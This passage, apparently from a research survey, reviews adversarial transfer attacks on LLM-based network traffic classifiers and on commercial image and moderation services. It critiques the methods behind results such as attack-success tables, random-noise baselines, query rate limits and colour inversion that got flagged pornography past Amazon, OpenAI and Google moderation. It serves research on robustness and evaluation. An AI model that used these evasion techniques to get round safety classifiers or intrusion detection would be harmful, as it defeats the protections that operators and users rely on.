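Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, assumed an attacker who trains a surrogate on public data and never queries the target. The classifiers sort records of network connections into normal traffic and types of attack. Each record has 25 to 83 features. The sender sets some directly, such as the number of bytes sent, and influences others only indirectly, such as connection rates. The rest depend on the remote server or the network. Li's attacks alter only the features that the sender sets directly, of which there are 14 to 27 depending on the dataset.

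The budgets run from 0.01 to 0.50 of each feature's range. For a byte count that goes up to 100,000, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 5,000 bytes. Li treats attacks with budgets of 0.30 and above as exploratory rather than realistic.

The surrogate is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The targets are LightGBM (another tree-based classifier), a small neural network, and seven language models that read each record as a line of text. The table gives success rates for a version of PGD, averaged over the budgets.

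| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (1999) | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |

The neural network looks by far the safest, but Li attributes its low attack success rates to a poor match with the tree-based surrogate. Wang and colleagues' purifiers showed how such a mismatch can be mistaken for robustness, and a direct attack on the network would help settle whether that happened here. Because of the mismatch, Li relies on the comparison with LightGBM, in which language models do worse on two datasets, about equally well on two and better on one.

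#### Transfer or instability?

Many of the language models' errors may have a cause other than transfer. Li tested one of the models with random changes to the same features as the surrogate attack, at a budget of 0.15. On RT-IoT2022, random changes succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the surrogate attack. On HIKARI-2021, the figures were 8.9% and 12.6%. When Li switched the records' text format to JSON, random changes did at least as well as the attack.

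Other results also suggest that the attacks' success does not come mainly from the surrogate's knowledge. On RT-IoT2022, the language models' error rate was already 46.6% at the smallest budget and rose only to 58.3% at the largest. The surrogate's type should also matter more if its knowledge were the main cause, but three very different surrogates (trees, a neural network and a simple linear model) had almost the same average success, between 49.6% and 50.5%.

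The attack itself may be partly random. Li estimates PGD's gradient by forward differences, raising each feature by 0.001. Few features will cross a threshold with a step that small, so many of these estimates are probably zero. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, and a feature whose estimate is zero stays at its random starting value.

Li also counts any wrong answer as a success, including an answer that matches no class. Mistaking one kind of attack for another therefore counts as a success, even though the classifier may still raise an alarm. Li doesn't check whether the altered traffic would still work as an attack, and some altered packet counts aren't whole numbers. On NSL-KDD, rounding them reduced success by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 and above, but by only 3.6% at 0.05.

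Adding adversarial examples to LightGBM's training data reduced the attack's success on HIKARI-2021 from 32.9% to zero at a budget of 0.05, with no loss on clean records. This evidence is limited because Li reports no test in which the attacker's surrogate has the same training, whereas DBMA's attacker steals from the defended system. A simpler defence, rounding features to steps of 0.05, cut LightGBM's error rate under attack on RT-IoT2022 from 14.8% to 5.9%. For a language model on HIKARI-2021, the same rounding raised the attack's success from 39.6% to 45.2%. A defence that works for one type of classifier therefore needs to be tested again on another.

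### Commercial services since 2025

Papernot's early attacks on Amazon and Google targeted classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves on those companies' platforms. Recent tests target the companies' own products, with widely varying assumptions about the attacker's access.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) crafted adversarial images on three public ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then sent only the finished images to five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for classification. Average accuracy fell from 79.18% to 47.54% with their new method, but only to 74.72% with MI-FGSM, an older attack. A tester who used only MI-FGSM would have measured a loss of 4.5 points instead of 31.6.

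Newer models can also be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often the attack works.

Tests on paid services can be very small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attacked Baidu's image-recognition service with 60 pictures and one surrogate, and reports success rates at least 5% higher than rival methods. If that means percentage points, the smallest lead is three pictures.

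Services limit how fast they can be queried, but these limits mainly delay a paying attacker rather than stop one. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists a limit of 20 requests a minute for the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face and a default of 10 a second for the paid version. Amazon allows 25 to 100 a second for tasks such as finding faces. At 10 a second, a query attack with 1,000 queries takes under two minutes, and DFME's 20 million queries would take about 23 days.

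Uploading can also damage an adversarial example, because many websites compress pictures. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested this on a local network that stood in for a remote service. They counted an example as surviving JPEG compression if the score for the attacker's chosen class fell by less than 0.05. Only 15.33% of Square Attack's examples survived, as did only 18.67% of those from their own attack, which they designed to withstand compression. A test that sends uncompressed pictures may therefore overstate the danger to a service that compresses uploads.

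A company's public interface may be a poor surrogate for its internal systems. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a way to protect photographs from malicious editing by altering them so that an editing service's moderation system rejects them. In a transfer attack with OpenAI's public moderation service as the surrogate, Square Attack produced changes that did not reliably affect the moderation inside commercial editing services. *MIRAGE* notes that the two kinds of moderation differ even within OpenAI.

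Some services can be fooled without a surrogate or a search. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) used about 600,000 queries to test simple image changes on the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. A change succeeded if the service accepted a pornographic picture it had previously flagged. Inverting the colours succeeded 43.97% of the time against Amazon, 8.11% against OpenAI and 6.29% against Google.

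A cap on pixel changes makes little sense here, because inversion can turn black into white while leaving the content recognisable. For changes of adjustable strength, Alecci and colleagues required a minimum score on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. With a minimum of 0.6, random black and white specks succeeded 45.53% of the time against Amazon and 30% to 32% against the other two. Testers should therefore credit the surrogate for a successful attack on such a service only if the attack beats random specks at the same similarity.
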